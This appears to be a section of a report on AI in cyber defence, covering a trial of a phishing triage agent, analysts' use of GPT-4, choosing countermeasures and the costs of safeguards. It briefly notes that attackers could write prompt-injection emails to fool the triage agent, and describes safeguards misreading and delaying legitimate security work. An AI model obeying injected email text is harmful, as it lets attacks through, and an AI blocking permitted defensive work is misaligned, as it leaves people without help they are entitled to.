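The best evidence on detection is a randomised trial. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The trial randomly divided 167 professional security analysts into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 real emails. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had classified as malicious at the top of the list. The third saw the emails in the same order but didn't know an AI had sorted them.

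Analysts with the agent identified 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the trial's original sample of 93 emails. With precision and recall of 80%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's measurements on larger samples, the ratio was about 5. It fell to 3.1 when the share of malicious emails was also higher, at 20%.

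About four fifths of the gain came from emails that the analysts no longer had to read. In normal use, the product closes any report that the agent classifies as harmless, and analysts see only the rest. To find out what people do when the agent is wrong, Bono altered some verdicts so that malicious emails appeared harmless. Analysts who saw these false verdicts missed 46% of the emails, while analysts without AI missed 17%.

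Automatically closing the reports that the agent dismisses saves a lot of time. But if the agent's recall is 80%, the trial's figures imply that this lets through about 11 more of every 100 malicious emails than if analysts read them all. The agent would flag 80 of the 100, and analysts would confirm 88% of those, or about 70. If analysts also read the other 20, they would catch 54% of them, or about 11, despite the agent's false verdicts. This conflicts with Bono's conclusion that showing analysts the dismissed emails has little benefit because they tend to agree with the agent anyway.

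Analysts without AI caught 79 in 100, and the difference from analysts with the agent was not statistically significant. Bono takes this to mean that the gain in speed does not reduce protection, but a real difference remains possible.

The trial also measured detection, not harm. The emails came from ordinary reports by Microsoft employees, and the senders presumably had not designed them to fool this agent. Attackers who know that a company uses such an agent have a reason to write emails that fool it. The agent has to read what attackers write, so David C's warnings about prompt injection apply to it. An email that it wrongly dismisses may not be checked again.

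Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2025), studied how security analysts choose to use AI. Over 10 months, 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, mostly for routine work such as interpreting technical data and editing text. Only 4% of requests were for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. CSIRO sees this as a sign that AI can support people's judgement without replacing it.

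The study describes how people used a model that is now old, and it did not measure whether they stopped more attacks. The analysts averaged about seven questions each per month, so the AI played a small part in their work. Analysts in Microsoft's trial relied more on an AI's verdicts, but they received those verdicts without asking for them. How much people defer to an AI may depend as much on the product's design as on their own caution.

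A good test of automated response would run the same attacker against the same network, once with a human team defending it and once with an AI-assisted team, and compare the damage each allowed. Checking whether alarms go off, as AISI did on its own cloud platform, isn't enough because an alarm prevents harm only if someone acts on it.

### Choosing between measures

An organisation can narrow its choice of countermeasures by asking what an attacker with the same access could do without AI. If the access alone is enough to do the damage, as with an administrator password, the remedy is to revoke that access or give it to fewer people, because better safeguards at an AI company would prevent almost none of the harm.

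Safeguards matter more when the AI supplies skill that the attacker lacks. A novice who can't get from a staff account to the main file store depends on the model for that step, and may not know how to set up another model. Refusals and bans could prevent most of the harm this novice would do, at least until easy-to-use open-weight agents are just as capable. These safeguards will do less against a state agency that has its own experts and computers. The targeted firm can hinder both attackers by making it harder to get from a staff account to the file store.

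When AI lets an attacker hit many more targets, the AI's developer may be able to spot one account attacking hundreds of them, a pattern no single victim would notice. If the developer shares that information, other companies can block the same attacker. Even so, the cheapest remedy may be to close the attacker's way in. In the firewall campaign of early 2026, that remedy would probably have been a second login check.

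A human team would rarely stop an intrusion that lasts only 13 minutes, like the one at the internet provider. An automated system with a 10% chance of stopping it each minute would succeed about 75% of the time. The system might also shut out legitimate users by mistake, so it makes most sense where a brief interruption does little harm.

An organisation should give its own AI agent only the permissions its task requires, as it would an employee. It also needs to monitor how the agent uses them.

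### The costs of defence

Every countermeasure has drawbacks, and an estimate of how well it works should subtract any harm it causes. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. A safeguard makes a hospital less safe if its classifier misreads a request from the hospital's security team and the team has to wait a day for help with a dangerous flaw.

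Hurried updates can also break things. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes a series of failures in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies that seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. According to the report, organisations are racing to patch flaws discovered with AI, and this can itself cause failures. The report doesn't establish how many of the November outages began that way.

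AI can change whether a company should test a security update before installing it. In a hypothetical example, a company normally tests each update for five days. Skipping the tests would create a 2% chance of an outage costing £500,000, an expected cost of £10,000. Waiting leaves the flaw open to an intrusion that would cost £1 million. If the chance of an intrusion is 0.1% a day, waiting has an expected cost of about £5,000, so the company should test first. If AI helps attackers exploit new flaws sooner and the chance rises to 1% a day, the expected cost of waiting rises to about £49,000, and the company should install the update immediately.

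It will then have more outages than before, even though it has made the right choice. It can reduce them by trying the update on a few machines for an hour or two first, and by making sure it can quickly undo a bad one.
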